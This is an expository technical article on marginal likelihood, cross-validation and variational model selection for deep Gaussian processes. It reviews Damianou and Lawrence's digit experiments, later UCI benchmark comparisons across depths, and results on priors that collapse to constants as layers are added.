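The proof uses a table with one row for each possible ordering of the data, listing the log probabilities of the step-by-step predictions. Every row adds up to log p(D | M), so the average row does too. Column i covers every way of predicting one example from i − 1 others, so its average is S(n − i + 1). The proof requires that the order of the examples carries no information and that each prediction comes from the posterior predictive distribution. With 150 examples, a single integral accounts for all of the roughly 10⁴⁵ possible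 held-out sets.

The most common special case, leave-one-out cross-validation, uses only S(1). S(1) is −0.77 per toss for the flexible coin model and −0.69 for the fair coin, so leave-one-out ranks the fair coin first, as the marginal likelihood does. The two methods can disagree, because leave-one-out measures prediction from nearly all the data, whereas the marginal likelihood also includes prediction from very little. *Bayesian Model Selection* (Kirsch, 2023) warns that such scores can rank models in opposite orders when data is scarce.

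The last term, S(n), uses no training data, so it measures only the prior. Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. This makes the marginal likelihood sensitive to priors that hardly affect the final predictions. In the line example from the previous section, with one observation of y = 2 at x = 1, the marginal likelihood favors a model with a slope by 1.9 to 1 if the slope's prior variance is 1, but favors a model without a slope by about 14 to 1 if the variance is 10,000. An infinitely wide prior makes the Occam factor zero, so the flat prior that predicted well in that section is useless for comparing models.

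More data doesn't necessarily remove the marginal likelihood's dependence on the prior. Fong and Holmes generated 100 points from a sloping line with noise and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic. With a prior variance of 0.1 or 1 for the coefficients other than the intercept, the marginal likelihood correctly favoured the line. With a variance of 10,000, it favoured the constant by about 7 to 1. Cross-validation can avoid this dependence by always training on a good share of the data before testing. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the marginal likelihood measures something different from how well a trained model will predict.

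The marginal likelihood still has practical advantages. In an account of an energy prediction competition, MacKay points out that all the data can be used for both fitting and comparison, and that the score doesn't have the noise of a cross-validation measure. The marginal likelihood also has a gradient, so a computer can tune many model settings at once.

The marginal likelihood needs no random splits, but it still depends on which data happened to arrive. MacKay proved in 1992 that if the data come from one of the models, that model's log marginal likelihood is higher on average than that of any other fixed model. The proof uses the same inequality that showed the Bayesian prediction has the lowest expected log loss. For ten tosses of a fair coin, the fair model has the higher marginal likelihood 89% of the time. If the coin's bias comes from the flexible model's uniform prior instead,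 the flexible model has the higher marginal likelihood only 55% of the time, because many biased coins produce sequences that look like a fair coin's.

### A penalty on functions

Adding parameters doesn't always lower the marginal likelihood, because the Occam factor depends on the prior. Rasmussen and Ghahramani (2001) demonstrated this in *Occam's Razor* with sums of sine and cosine waves. A model of order D has 2D + 1 weights and uses frequencies up to D. They took 24 noisy points from a step function that jumps from −1 to 1 and fitted models of orders 0 to 11.

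With the same prior variance for the weights at every frequency, the marginal likelihood peaked around order 6. In this family, higher orders make the functions drawn from the prior more jagged. Rasmussen and Ghahramani then made the prior variance inversely proportional to the cube of the frequency, so that adding high frequencies barely changed the functions. The peak disappeared, and once the order was high enough, raising it further didn't change the marginal likelihood, the predictions or their error bars. These large models also gave more believable error bars than the order-6 model from the first family, which predicted a dip in a gap between the data points with narrow error bars.

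In a further test they fixed the order at 200, which gives 401 weights for 24 data points, and varied how fast the prior variance fell with frequency. The marginal likelihood was highest when the variance fell roughly as the inverse cube of frequency. The penalty still applied, but to priors that allowed needlessly complicated functions.

The same reasoning explains how a Gaussian process can have a useful marginal likelihood despite having infinitely many parameters. A very short length-scale lets the curve pass close to every point, but it also makes so many other datasets possible that the observed one becomes improbable. So comparing a one-layer model with a five-layer model means comparing two priors over functions. Extra depth lowers the marginal likelihood only if it spreads probability over functions that don't suit the data.

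### MacKay's experiments of 1992

MacKay brought this method to neural networks in two 1992 papers. *Bayesian Interpolation* mainly concerns simpler models, for which the Gaussian form of the Occam factor is exact. MacKay fitted 37 noisy points with polynomials, splines, rows of identical bumps and small neural networks. The best log evidence was −5.6 for the splines, −12.6 for a network with eight hidden units and 25 parameters, and −47 for the polynomials. A second, smoother dataset came from a Hermite function, which is a polynomial multiplied by a bell curve. For these data, the family of Hermite functions had a log evidence of 42.2, against 27.1 for the next best family, so its evidence was more than a million times greater.

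MacKay also checked the evidence against test error. Different types of spline, fitted to the 37 training points, ranked similarly on both measures. Test error was noisier, even though it used 90 additional points. When MacKay used it to choose how strongly to smooth the curve, two test sets gave answers farther apart than the whole range of uncertainty from the evidence.

The companion paper, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, studied networks that learned a simulated robot arm's position from its joint angles. With one weight-decay constant for all the weights, the evidence predicted test error poorly. MacKay took this as a sign that the prior was wrong, since weights in different parts of a network need not have similar sizes. When he gave each group of weights its own constant, the evidence correlated well with test error. A third paper, *The Evidence Framework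 Applied to Classification Networks*, used the evidence to rank classifiers with different numbers of hidden units.

MacKay claimed a good correlation between the marginal likelihood and generalization only for models well matched to the problem. In the robot-arm experiment, he found that the first prior was poorly matched only by comparing the marginal likelihood with test error, so he still needed held-out data.

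## How does a deep Gaussian process learn from 150 digits?

The digit model of Damianou and Lawrence describes each image by a few unobserved numbers, and those numbers by others in the layer above. It has no inputs or labels, unlike MacKay's networks, which learned to predict outputs from inputs. The model is Bayesian because it averages over the unobserved numbers and the functions that connect them.

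### Images as positions in a small space

An image of 16 by 16 pixels is a list of 256 brightness values, but handwritten sixes differ in far fewer ways, such as their slant, their width and the size of the loop. The Gaussian process latent variable model (GP-LVM), which Lawrence introduced in 2004, gives each image a position in a space with a few dimensions. It models the brightness of each pixel as a smooth function of that position, plus noise, and gives each function a Gaussian process prior. Unlike the inputs in ordinary regression, the positions are latent variables, meaning that they are unobserved, so the fitting procedure has to infer them along with the functions.

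In *Hierarchical Gaussian Process Latent Variable Models*, Lawrence and Moore (2007) stacked these models, so that another Gaussian process generates the positions, and used the result to visualise recordings of human motion. They used a MAP estimate for each position. With ten dimensions and 150 images, that would mean fitting 1,500 numbers in a single layer. Damianou and Lawrence point out that the method needs a strong prior on the top layer and gives no estimate of the marginal likelihood. The researcher therefore has to specify the structure in advance, and can't use the MAP score to choose it because the score typically rises with every extra dimension, as Damianou (2015) explains in the thesis *Deep Gaussian Processes and Variational Propagation of Uncertainty*.

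Bayesian inference was no easier for restricted Boltzmann machines, the stacked binary networks that were standard at the time. Estimating the likelihood of even one parameter setting required laborious sampling, so averaging over all settings looked hopeless.

### Two layers and an integral without a formula

For image n, a deep Gaussian process with two hidden layers generates the pixels yₙ as follows:

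zₙ ~ N(0, I)

xₙ = g(zₙ) + noise

yₙ = f(xₙ) + noise

Each coordinate of g and f is a separate draw from a Gaussian process. The position xₙ determines the image up to noise, and zₙ determines xₙ in the same way. A one-layer model omits zₙ and puts the N(0, I) prior directly on xₙ. For regression, known inputs replace zₙ.

Stacking Gaussian processes makes the outputs no longer jointly Gaussian, so the model can capture behaviour that a single Gaussian process handles badly. In his thesis, Damianou fitted 40 points from a function that drops suddenly from 1 to 0. A standard Gaussian process smoothed over the drop and gave overly wide error bars near the data. With three hidden layers, nearly all the sampled curves stayed close to 0 or 1, because each layer pushed the points a little further towards those two levels.

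Let Y, X and Z stand for the values of yₙ, xₙ and zₙ for all images. The log marginal likelihood is

log p(Y) = log ∫∫ p(Y | X) p(X | Z) p(Z) dX dZ

If we knew X, the first factor would be easy. The values of one pixel across the 150 images, collected in a list y, would be jointly Gaussian, with log probability

−½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log |K + σ²I| − 75 log 2π

Here σ² is the noise variance and K is the 150 by 150 matrix of kernel values for each pair of positions. We don't know X, so we have to integrate over it, but every entry of K depends on X nonlinearly. The integrand contains the inverse and determinant of that matrix, so the integral has no closed form. The factor p(X | Z) causes the same problem one layer up.

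### From Jensen's inequality to a sum over layers

Damianou and Lawrence replace the integral with a quantity they can compute. Write h for all the unknowns together, and let Q(h) be any probability distribution over them. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

log p(Y) = log ∫ Q(h) [p(Y, h) / Q(h)] dh ≥ ∫ Q(h) log [p(Y, h) / Q(h)] dh = F

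F is the variational lower bound, or ELBO. It equals log p(Y) minus KL(Q‖p(h | Y)), the divergence of Q from the true posterior. Raising F by adjusting Q therefore brings Q closer to the posterior.

For the line with one observation, y = 2 at x = 1, the log marginal likelihood is −2.27 nats and the posterior for the slope is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.5. If Q equals that posterior, F is also −2.27. If Q has the right mean but a variance of only 0.1, F drops to −2.67, which leaves a gap of 0.40 nats.

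A Gaussian Q for the positions is not enough for a deep Gaussian process, because F would still contain the average of log p(f | X), which again involves the inverse and determinant of K. Here f stands for the values of the lower functions at the positions X. Damianou and Lawrence solve this with a method that Titsias and Lawrence developed in 2010 for the one-layer model. The method adds the values u of the same functions at M extra inputs, called inducing points. The extra values don't change the model, because integrating over u gives back the original one. If the inducing points are well placed, u nearly determines the functions everywhere else.

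Let g now stand for the values of the upper functions at Z, and v for their values at inducing points of their own. The joint distribution of everything is

p(Y | f) p(f | u, X) p(u) × p(X | g) p(g | v, Z) p(v) × p(Z)

and the approximation is

Q = p(f | u, X) q(u) q(X) × p(g | v, Z) q(v) q(Z)

The two factors that cause the difficulty, p(f | u, X) and p(g | v, Z), appear in both expressions, so they cancel in the ratio inside the logarithm:

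F = ∫ Q log [ p(Y | f) p(u) p(X | g) p(v) p(Z) / ( q(u) q(X) q(v) q(Z) ) ]

The only matrices left to invert contain kernel values between inducing points, which don't depend on X or Z. The positions now enter only through averages of kernel values, and of products of two kernel values, under a Gaussian. These have formulas for common kernels. In one dimension, if a position has mean μ and variance s, the average of exp(−w(x − a)²/2) for an inducing point at a is

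(1 + ws)^(−1/2) exp( −w(μ − a)² / (2(1 + ws)) )

When w = 1 and μ = a, the average is 1 if the position is known exactly and 0.71 if its variance is 1, so uncertainty about a position weakens its link to the inducing point.

Grouping the terms by layer gives

F = [ ⟨log p(Y | f)⟩ − KL(q(u)‖p(u)) ] + [ ⟨log p(X | g)⟩ − KL(q(v)‖p(v)) ] + H(q(X)) − KL(q(Z)‖p(Z))

where angle brackets denote averages under Q. The first bracket measures how well the lower functions reproduce the images from uncertain positions, minus a cost for moving those functions away from their prior. The second does the same for the upper functions, with the positions X as their output. H(q(X)) is the entropy of q(X), which is larger when the positions are less certain. The last term is the cost of moving Z away from its prior. Each further layer adds one more bracket and one more entropy term. For N images, the work for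 each Gaussian process grows as NM² instead of N³.

A computer maximises F by following its gradient, as in ordinary network training, but the quantities it adjusts include the means and variances of q(X) and q(Z) and the locations of the inducing points. A one-layer model with ten dimensions and 150 images has 3,000 such means and variances. They belong to the approximation, not the model, so adding more can tighten the bound without making the model more flexible. Their number grows in proportion to the dataset. This matters little for 150 images, but it led Dai, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Variational Auto-encoded Deep Gaussian Processes*, to compute them with a neural network instead. Hensman and Lawrence (2014), in *Nested Variational Compression in Deep Gaussian Processes*, derived a different bound that suits parallel computation.

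### Switching off dimensions

The researcher still has to choose how many dimensions each layer has. Damianou and Lawrence start with more than they expect to need and let the fit switch off the rest, a technique known as automatic relevance determination (ARD). It uses a kernel with a separate weight w_q for each dimension q:

k(x, x′) = σ² exp( −½ Σ_q w_q (x_q − x′_q)² )

In this formula, σ² sets the amplitude of the functions. For example, suppose two positions differ by 1 in the first dimension and by 3 in the second. With σ² and both weights at 1, the kernel is 0.007, so the two images are almost unrelated. Setting the second weight to 0 raises the kernel to 0.61, and the second dimension no longer affects the images.

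Maximising the bound tends to give a dimension zero weight unless it improves the fit by more than the penalty for using it. Suppose that in a one-layer model the data narrow each image's coordinate in some dimension from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.1. The penalty is then about log 10, or 2.3 nats, per image, which corresponds to an Occam factor of a tenth for each image and comes to 345 nats for 150 images. If the dimension's weight is zero, the coordinates can keep their prior distribution and there is no penalty.

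A MAP fit has no comparable penalty. It can shrink all the coordinates towards zero, where the prior density is highest, and raise the weight to compensate, which leaves the kernel unchanged. Damianou's thesis compares the two approaches on measurements of oil flow, giving each ten dimensions. The variational fit pushed the weights of unneeded dimensions towards zero, while the MAP fit overfitted.

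Maximising the variational bound gives a single value for each ARD weight, amplitude and noise level, not a distribution over values. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty on the Inputs of Gaussian Process Models* (2014), which presents the one-layer bound in detail, nevertheless describes a deep Gaussian process as marginalising all the uncertainty in its parameters and latent variables. Damianou notes that a fully Bayesian approach would put priors on the kernel parameters too.

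### Synthetic functions and a high five

Damianou and Lawrence first tried the method on data from a known hierarchy. One signal at the top generated two intermediate signals, which together generated ten-dimensional observations. The deep Gaussian process used ARD to find the right number of dimensions in each layer, and its signals resembled the true ones more closely than those from stacked versions of two standard methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and Isomap. Damianou and Lawrence had given those other methods the correct dimensions in advance.

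The second experiment tested prediction. Damianou and Lawrence passed 120 equally spaced inputs through one randomly drawn Gaussian process and its outputs through another, which produced ten-dimensional data with abrupt changes and long-range correlations. They hid the intermediate values, trained on 25 random points and tested on the other 95. Over ten repeats, each with new data, they compared a standard Gaussian process with a deep one that had one more layer than the process that generated the data. They report that the deep model predicted better, and they credit the Bayesian treatment with preventing the extra layer from doing harm.

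Both models in that comparison were Bayesian, however, so the difference between them measures the value of depth. Testing the explanation would have required a deep model with the same layers but point estimates of the hidden values. The data also came from a stack of Gaussian processes, so they suited the model's prior better than a real dataset might.

Damianou and Lawrence first tested the model on real data using a recording that Lawrence and Moore had used in 2007, in which two people walk towards each other and high-five. Each of the 78 frames has 62 measurements of each person's pose, so the data has more dimensions (124) than frames. The model had a separate lower layer for each person, with its own ARD weights, and a shared layer above. After fitting, two of the lower dimensions had non-zero weights for both people, which makes sense because their movements were similar but in opposite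 directions. Samples from the top layer varied the whole sequence, while samples from the layer below changed only small parts, such as one person's hand.

The 2007 method needed the exact structure in advance and a prior that made the positions change smoothly over time. The variational method produced similar-looking maps of the motion without either. This is direct evidence that averaging over latent variables can replace choices a researcher would make by hand. But Damianou and Lawrence compare the results using plots of the latent spaces, and they report no prediction error for the motion data.

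### Three digits and five depths

The digit experiment used 50 images each of the digits 0, 1 and 6 from the US Postal Service (USPS) collection. Damianou and Lawrence fitted models with one to five hidden layers. They initialised each layer by reducing the dimensions of the one below it, starting from the images. They tried both PCA and a Bayesian GP-LVM for this step and found little difference in the end result.

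The test of the learned features was whether each image's nearest neighbour in the latent space showed the same digit. The one-layer model, with ten latent dimensions, made five errors, while the five-layer model, with four dimensions in its top layer, made one. The lower bound also rose with the number of layers, which is the basis for the paper's claim about depth.

Different layers appeared to capture variation at different scales. Samples from the layers nearest the pixels varied local details, such as whether a 0 closed completely or how big the loop of a 6 was, while samples from the top layer varied the whole image. In the thesis, Damianou observes that the lowest layer used the most dimensions and the higher layers progressively fewer. The lowest layer also used more dimensions than the shallow model's single layer.

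### Does a higher bound mean a better depth?

A rise in the bound is weaker evidence than it seems, because a deep model can reproduce a shallower one. Suppose the amplitude of the upper functions is zero and the noise on X has variance 1. Then X has the N(0, I) prior of the one-layer model, Z has no effect on the images, and the two bounds are equal. Fitting sets the amplitude and the noise to the values that maximise the bound, so adding a layer can't lower the best achievable bound. The coin's maximum likelihood behaved in the same way.

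Damianou saw this behaviour in models with more than five layers, which tended to switch off the extra ones by inflating the noise. These models were also numerically unstable and needed very careful initialisation. Switching off layers can still be a way to choose depth, since the number of active layers depends on the data. But it means the bound alone does not penalise the kernel settings that each new layer adds.

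Damianou and Lawrence also considered the BIC, which penalizes extra parameters, and reported in a footnote that it didn't change the ranking of the models. With 150 observations, the penalty is 2.5 nats per parameter. A layer with ten input dimensions has 12 parameters (ten ARD weights, an amplitude and a noise level), so adding such a layer would have to raise the bound by about 30 nats to offset the penalty. The five-layer model evidently gained enough to stay ahead, although the BIC is only a rough correction.

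The gap between the bound and the true marginal likelihood is harder to check. For models with one and five layers,

log p(Y | M₅) − log p(Y | M₁) = (F₅ − F₁) + (gap₅ − gap₁)

A higher bound for five layers therefore guarantees a higher marginal likelihood only if the gap between the bound and the log marginal likelihood is at least as large for five layers as for one.

One part of the gap is likely to grow with depth. The approximation treats the layers as independent, with separate factors for q(X) and q(Z), and Damianou acknowledges in his thesis that this is not the optimal choice. Ustyuzhaninov, Bodin and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional uncertainty in deep Gaussian processes*, illustrate the problem with three layers that each keep their input or flip its sign. If all eight combinations are equally probable beforehand and the final output equals the input, only the four combinations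 with an even number of flips fit the data. The marginal likelihood is then 1/2, and its logarithm is −0.69. An approximation with independent layers has to put all its probability on one combination, because leaving the sign uncertain in any layer would sometimes give an output with the wrong sign. The bound is therefore log(1/8), or −2.08. With five such layers the true value is still −0.69, but the bound is −3.47. With one layer the bound is exact.

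In this example, the bound understates the case for the deeper model. If this were the only kind of gap in the digit models, the bound would also understate the case for five layers. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) supports this explanation for real deep Gaussian processes, reporting that approximations with correlated layers reach better bounds and preserve more uncertainty within each layer.

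Other sources of error could affect either the one-layer or the five-layer model more. The true posterior over positions may have several peaks where q(X) has only one, there may be too few inducing points, and the gradient search may stop at a poor local maximum. According to *Decision-Making with Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2020), choosing a model by its bound biases the choice towards models with tight bounds.

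General theory gives the practice some support. *Consistency of ELBO maximization for model selection* (2018) proves that the method is consistent as the sample grows if one of the candidates is the true model. *Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation* (2023) proves that the model with the highest bound predicts comparably to the best candidate even if all of them are wrong. Neither theorem gives the size of the gap for a deep Gaussian process fitted to 150 images. Damianou and Lawrence report the order of the five bounds but not their values, so readers can't judge how large a difference between the gaps would overturn the ranking.

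The assumption of independent layers also weakens the claim that the treatment is fully Bayesian. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues approximate the variance that comes out of a layer as

σ² + s² [ (μ′)² + (σ²)″ ]

where s² is the variance of the layer's input, μ′ is the slope of its mean function, σ² is the layer's own variance and (σ²)″ is the second derivative of that variance. Unless the inducing points cover the inputs poorly, the bracket is positive and uncertainty from one layer adds to the next. With nearly noiseless data, that extra variance would spoil the fit, so the best approximation makes the intermediate layers almost deterministic. The model then averages over very few of the ways in which its layers could combine to produce the data, and it behaves like a one-layer Gaussian process with a transformed kernel. Noisy data can leave some variance in the layers, but Ustyuzhaninov and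 colleagues attribute it to the noise itself, not to uncertainty about how the layers combine.

### Five errors or one

The nearest-neighbour scores are too weak to show, independently of the bound, that the deeper model is better. The fall from five errors to one involves only 2.7% of the images. Even if the deeper model corrected four images and spoiled none, a four-to-none split in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight. The test is also easy because it includes only three of the ten digits, which avoids confusions such as 4 with 9 or 3 with 5.

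All 150 images were part of the training data, so the scores measure how well the features separate images that the model has already fitted. The paper doesn't compare these scores with those from nearest neighbours in the raw pixels, so we can't tell how much of that separation the model added. Damianou and Lawrence also didn't train a network by SGD on the same images or fit a deep Gaussian process with MAP positions, so the experiment doesn't test whether gradient training would have done worse. It does show that fitting a five-layer model to 150 images is feasible and gives sensible features.

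Damianou's thesis adds a test on new images, using 150 images of three digits for training and another 150 of the same digits for testing. Damianou learned the features without labels and then trained two standard classifiers on them. With features from the one-layer GP-LVM, the classifiers labelled 94% to 96% of the test images correctly, making six to nine errors. With features from a shallow variant that takes the images as inputs as well as outputs, they made two to four errors. Damianou also tried deeper models, but they gave results similar to the shallow ones and were harder to optimise, so the published scores cover only the shallow models.

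## Do deep Gaussian processes gain from depth on small datasets?

Extra layers can be harmless on a small dataset without improving predictions, as in Damianou's test on new digits, so evidence that they do no harm doesn't show that they help. In later experiments, some designs went from two layers to five with little or no harm, but depth brought few gains on datasets of under 2,000 examples.

### Sampling through the layers

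The 2013 bound relied on treating the layers as independent. Salimbeni and Deisenroth (2017), in *Doubly Stochastic Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes*, report that maximising that bound tended to switch layers off. Their method instead passes samples through the whole model. For a training input x, it sets f₀ = x and draws the output of each layer l from the output before it:

f_l = μ_l(f_{l−1}) + ε_l √s_l(f_{l−1})

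Here μ_l and s_l are the mean and variance of the layer's function under the approximate posterior, and ε_l is a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian. Each layer takes the previous layer's sampled value as input, so the outputs of successive layers stay dependent.

Each layer again has inducing points, and the values u_l at those points have a Gaussian approximate posterior q(u_l). Under this approximation, the distribution of a function value depends only on its own input. The computer can therefore send each example through the layers separately, without a matrix that links all the examples. The lower bound on the log marginal likelihood becomes

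F = Σᵢ ⟨log p(yᵢ | f_L(xᵢ))⟩ − Σ_l KL(q(u_l)‖p(u_l))

The first sum measures how well the last layer, L, predicts the outputs, and each layer adds one penalty for moving its function away from the prior. The average in angle brackets has no formula, so the method estimates it from samples, and it also uses a random batch of examples at each step, as SGD does. The method is called "doubly stochastic" because of these two sources of randomness, neither of which biases the gradient.

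The approximation still treats the inducing values of different layers as independent. Perlino, Hamelijnck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Gaussian Processes on Directed Acyclic Graphs* that it therefore can't represent uncertainty about how unobserved layers combine. The bound can still be looser for deeper models, as in the earlier sign-flipping example. Salimbeni and Deisenroth compared depths on held-out data, which avoids this problem.

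They also changed the prior by giving the inner layers a linear mean function instead of the standard zero mean. If a layer has as many outputs as inputs, this function returns its input, so the layer computes h + g(h), where h is the input and g is a zero-mean Gaussian process. Training starts with g close to zero at the inducing points, so a five-layer model is initially close to a one-layer model.

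### Eight datasets and up to five layers

Salimbeni and Deisenroth tested the method on eight regression datasets from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). They held out a random 10% of the rows for testing and repeated this 20 times. The deep models had two to five layers with 100 inducing points per layer, and the one-layer models had either 100 or 500. The scores below are average log probabilities of the test outputs, so higher is better.

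| Dataset | Rows | One layer, 100 points | One layer, 500 points | Two layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 506 | −2.47 | −2.40 | −2.47 | −2.49 |
| Building energy | 768 | −1.29 | −0.63 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | −3.18 | −3.09 | −3.12 | −3.13 |
| Red wine quality | 1,599 | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| Robot arm | 8,192 | 0.97 | 1.15 | 1.34 | 1.38 |
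| Power plant | 9,568 | −2.79 | −2.75 | −2.75 | −2.73 |
| Naval propulsion | 11,934 | 6.57 | 7.01 | 6.76 | 6.41 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | −2.91 | −2.83 | −2.81 | −2.71 |

On the four smallest datasets, going from two layers to five lowered the score by at most 0.02, which is within the standard errors. This supports Salimbeni and Deisenroth's conclusion that extra layers do not cause overfitting, even with a few hundred examples.

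The evidence that depth helps is much weaker on small datasets. Salimbeni and Deisenroth write that the deepest model was the best on five of the eight datasets, but by their scores it was best on only three, including a tie with the four-layer model on the robot arm dataset. All three have more than 8,000 rows. On the four smallest datasets, the one-layer model with 500 inducing points beat every deep model, mostly by small margins.

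On the building energy data, a second layer raised the score from −1.29 to −0.73 with 100 inducing points per layer, but a single layer with 500 points reached −0.63. Much of the second layer's benefit may therefore have come from compensating for too few inducing points. Adding inducing points takes little compute when there are so few examples. The Boston training sets had only about 455 rows, so 500 points leave hardly anything to approximate.

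In these tests, depth helped most on the largest dataset, a billion New York taxi trips, where Salimbeni and Deisenroth report that five layers cut the error in predicted journey time by 21% compared with one layer.

### The same method in 2026

*Onsager-Machlup Posterior Transport for Deep Gaussian Processes* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2017 method with newer ones on seven UCI datasets. The paper's own method starts with random inducing values and moves them along a learned path towards values that fit the data, so the approximate posterior doesn't have to be Gaussian. The table gives root-mean-square error on test data (lower is better).

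| Dataset | Rows | 2017 method, 2 layers | 2017 method, 5 layers | New method, 2 layers | New method, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 0.467 | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.350 |
| Boston house prices | 506 | 0.436 | 0.481 | 0.426 | 0.462 |
| Building energy | 768 | 0.282 | 0.276 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| Toxicity (qsar) | 908 | 0.632 | 0.656 | 0.680 | 0.669 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 0.462 | 0.471 | 0.433 | 0.469 |
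| Power plant | 9,568 | 0.270 | 0.373 | 0.247 | 0.249 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 0.837 | 0.833 | 0.745 | 0.683 |

When the 2017 method went from two layers to five, its error rose by 38% on the power plant data. On six other datasets, the change ranged from a 2% fall to a 10% rise, so Xu and colleagues' description of the error as barely changing with depth is fair for those six. The comparison doesn't include a one-layer model, so it can't show whether two layers were better than one.

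In Xu and colleagues' tests, the 2017 method also gained almost nothing from depth on the protein data, where Salimbeni and Deisenroth had seen the error fall by 7% between two and five layers. Xu and colleagues wrote their own implementation and describe its layers as having mean zero, which may explain part of the difference.

With the new method, extra layers helped on the protein data but seemed to hurt on the yacht data, the smallest set. However, its figures in the table average only three runs. In a separate ten-run comparison, its yacht error with two layers was 0.327, only slightly below the 0.350 with five layers.

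Improving the inference had a larger effect than adding layers. In the ten-run comparison, with two layers in both models, the new method's error on the yacht data was a third lower than the 2017 method's. It also did better on five other datasets and tied on the toxicity data. The closest rival to Xu and colleagues' method was DBVI, another recent method, which adds random noise along the path. The new method did better than DBVI on the power plant and protein data, but worse on the Boston, energy and concrete data. Xu and colleagues suggest that the added noise helps on small, noisy datasets.

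The new method predicts better, but its training objective isn't a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, so researchers can't use that objective to rank depths as Damianou and Lawrence proposed in 2013. Xu and colleagues also built two versions that maximise a true bound, but both predicted less accurately.

### When extra layers do harm

In *Continuous-depth Deep Gaussian Processes*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with one to ten layers on 300 points from a noisy nonlinear function and tested them on 500 more. The errors of a plain deep Gaussian process rose sharply as layers were added. A residual version, in which each layer adds a correction g(h) to its input h, also got worse at larger depths, but less so. Salimbeni and Deisenroth's linear mean gives their inner layers the same form when the dimensions match, which may be why they saw no harm from five layers.

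Li and colleagues attribute the decline to deeper models being harder to train. They prove an upper limit on how sensitive the training objective is to its parameters. This limit contains the product of the factors by which successive layers can stretch small differences. If each of ten layers stretches differences by a factor of 1.5, a small change in the first layer's output can grow 38-fold through the remaining nine. Residual connections reduce this growth because each layer only has to learn a correction to its input.

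On six benchmark datasets, the plain deep model never had a lower log loss than a one-layer Gaussian process. The residual model clearly beat the one-layer process on only one dataset, a small sample of robot-arm data, with a log loss of 0.44 compared with 1.47. But a Gaussian process whose noise level varies with the input also scored 0.44 on that dataset, so the improvement didn't require a deep model.

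Li and colleagues' own models replace the stack of layers with a gradual, continuous transformation of the input. One or the other had the best log loss on three of the six datasets. On synthetic data whose behaviour changes across the input range, the better one scored 0.41 against 0.99 for the one-layer model, though its score varied widely between runs. So depth in some form may still help when a single length-scale doesn't suit the whole function.

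### Priors that collapse to constants

Another reason to avoid zero means is a problem with the prior that Duvenaud and colleagues identified in 2014. In a long stack of zero-mean Gaussian processes, different inputs can end up with almost the same output, so a function drawn from the prior is nearly constant.

To see how this happens, suppose every layer has d inputs and d outputs, each output has variance 1, and the kernel is exp(−v²/(2r²)), where v is the distance between two inputs and r is the length-scale. Two points at distance v then have outputs whose difference is Gaussian in each coordinate, with variance 2(1 − exp(−v²/(2r²))). The squared distance after the layer is therefore

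v′² = 2(1 − exp(−v²/(2r²))) X

where X is the sum of the squares of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. When v is small, this is approximately

v′² ≈ (X/r²) v²

Each layer thus multiplies the squared distance by a random factor, which changes the logarithm of the squared distance by log X − 2 log r. The average change is ψ(d/2) + log 2 − 2 log r, where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. If this average is negative, the points move closer together as layers are added.

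Setting the average to zero gives the threshold that Kozdoba and Mannor (2026) prove in *How Deep Are Deep GPs, Really?*:

r_c(d) = √2 exp(ψ(d/2)/2)

The length-scale threshold is about 0.53 in one dimension, 3.00 in ten and 9.95 in a hundred. If the length-scale is longer than this, the distance between any two points shrinks to zero exponentially fast, with probability 1. If it is shorter, the function values converge to a limiting distribution that is neither constant nor Gaussian.

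The shrinkage can matter after only a few layers. In one dimension with r = 1, each layer typically shrinks the distance between two nearby points to 53% of its previous value. Five layers reduce it to about 4% of the original distance, and ten layers to about 0.2%.

Kozdoba and Mannor recount that Dunlop and colleagues had already proved in 2018 that the prior collapses when r is greater than √d. That proof used the average squared distance between points, which a few very large values can keep high even while most pairs move closer together. For example, with r = 0.7 in one dimension, a layer doubles the average squared distance between nearby points, but the typical squared distance falls by 43%. The new threshold accounts for this difference. It is well below the old one in one dimension (0.53 against 1) but only slightly below it in a hundred (9.95 against 10).

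Staying below the threshold doesn't guarantee a useful prior either. Kozdoba and Mannor simulated 1,000 points passing through 1,000 layers in 100 dimensions. At 90% of the threshold, the outputs looked like independent Gaussian noise, and clusters and other structure became visible only between about 99% and 100%. A few observations give little information about the rest of the function if its values at different inputs are almost independent, and the model can hardly represent any variation if the function is almost constant.

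The theorem applies to the prior in the limit of infinite depth, for equal layer widths and this particular kernel. A five-layer model fitted to data is far from that limit and can adjust its length-scales, so the theorem doesn't prove that such a model will predict badly. It does show that adding layers changes the prior over functions, even if each layer looks reasonable on its own.

Duvenaud and colleagues suggested feeding the original input into every layer, and Perlino and colleagues prove that this prevents the collapse for the kernel above. Suppose that at every layer, given the earlier layers, the difference between two different inputs' values has a standard deviation of at least s. Then, in the long run, the difference exceeds s/2 in at least 62% of layers. The inputs therefore stay distinguishable, but the result doesn't show that a deeper model predicts better than a single layer.

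### Functions made of simpler functions

The strongest theoretical case for depth concerns functions that are themselves compositions. Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions*, study functions of the form

f(x₁, …, x_d) = h(g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d))

where h and every gᵢ take a single number and have bounded values and slopes. The function f may have many inputs, but all the unknown parts are one-dimensional. Averaged over the inputs, the smallest possible worst-case error for this class shrinks as n^(−1/3) with n examples, apart from logarithmic factors. A suitably designed deep Gaussian process comes close to this rate.

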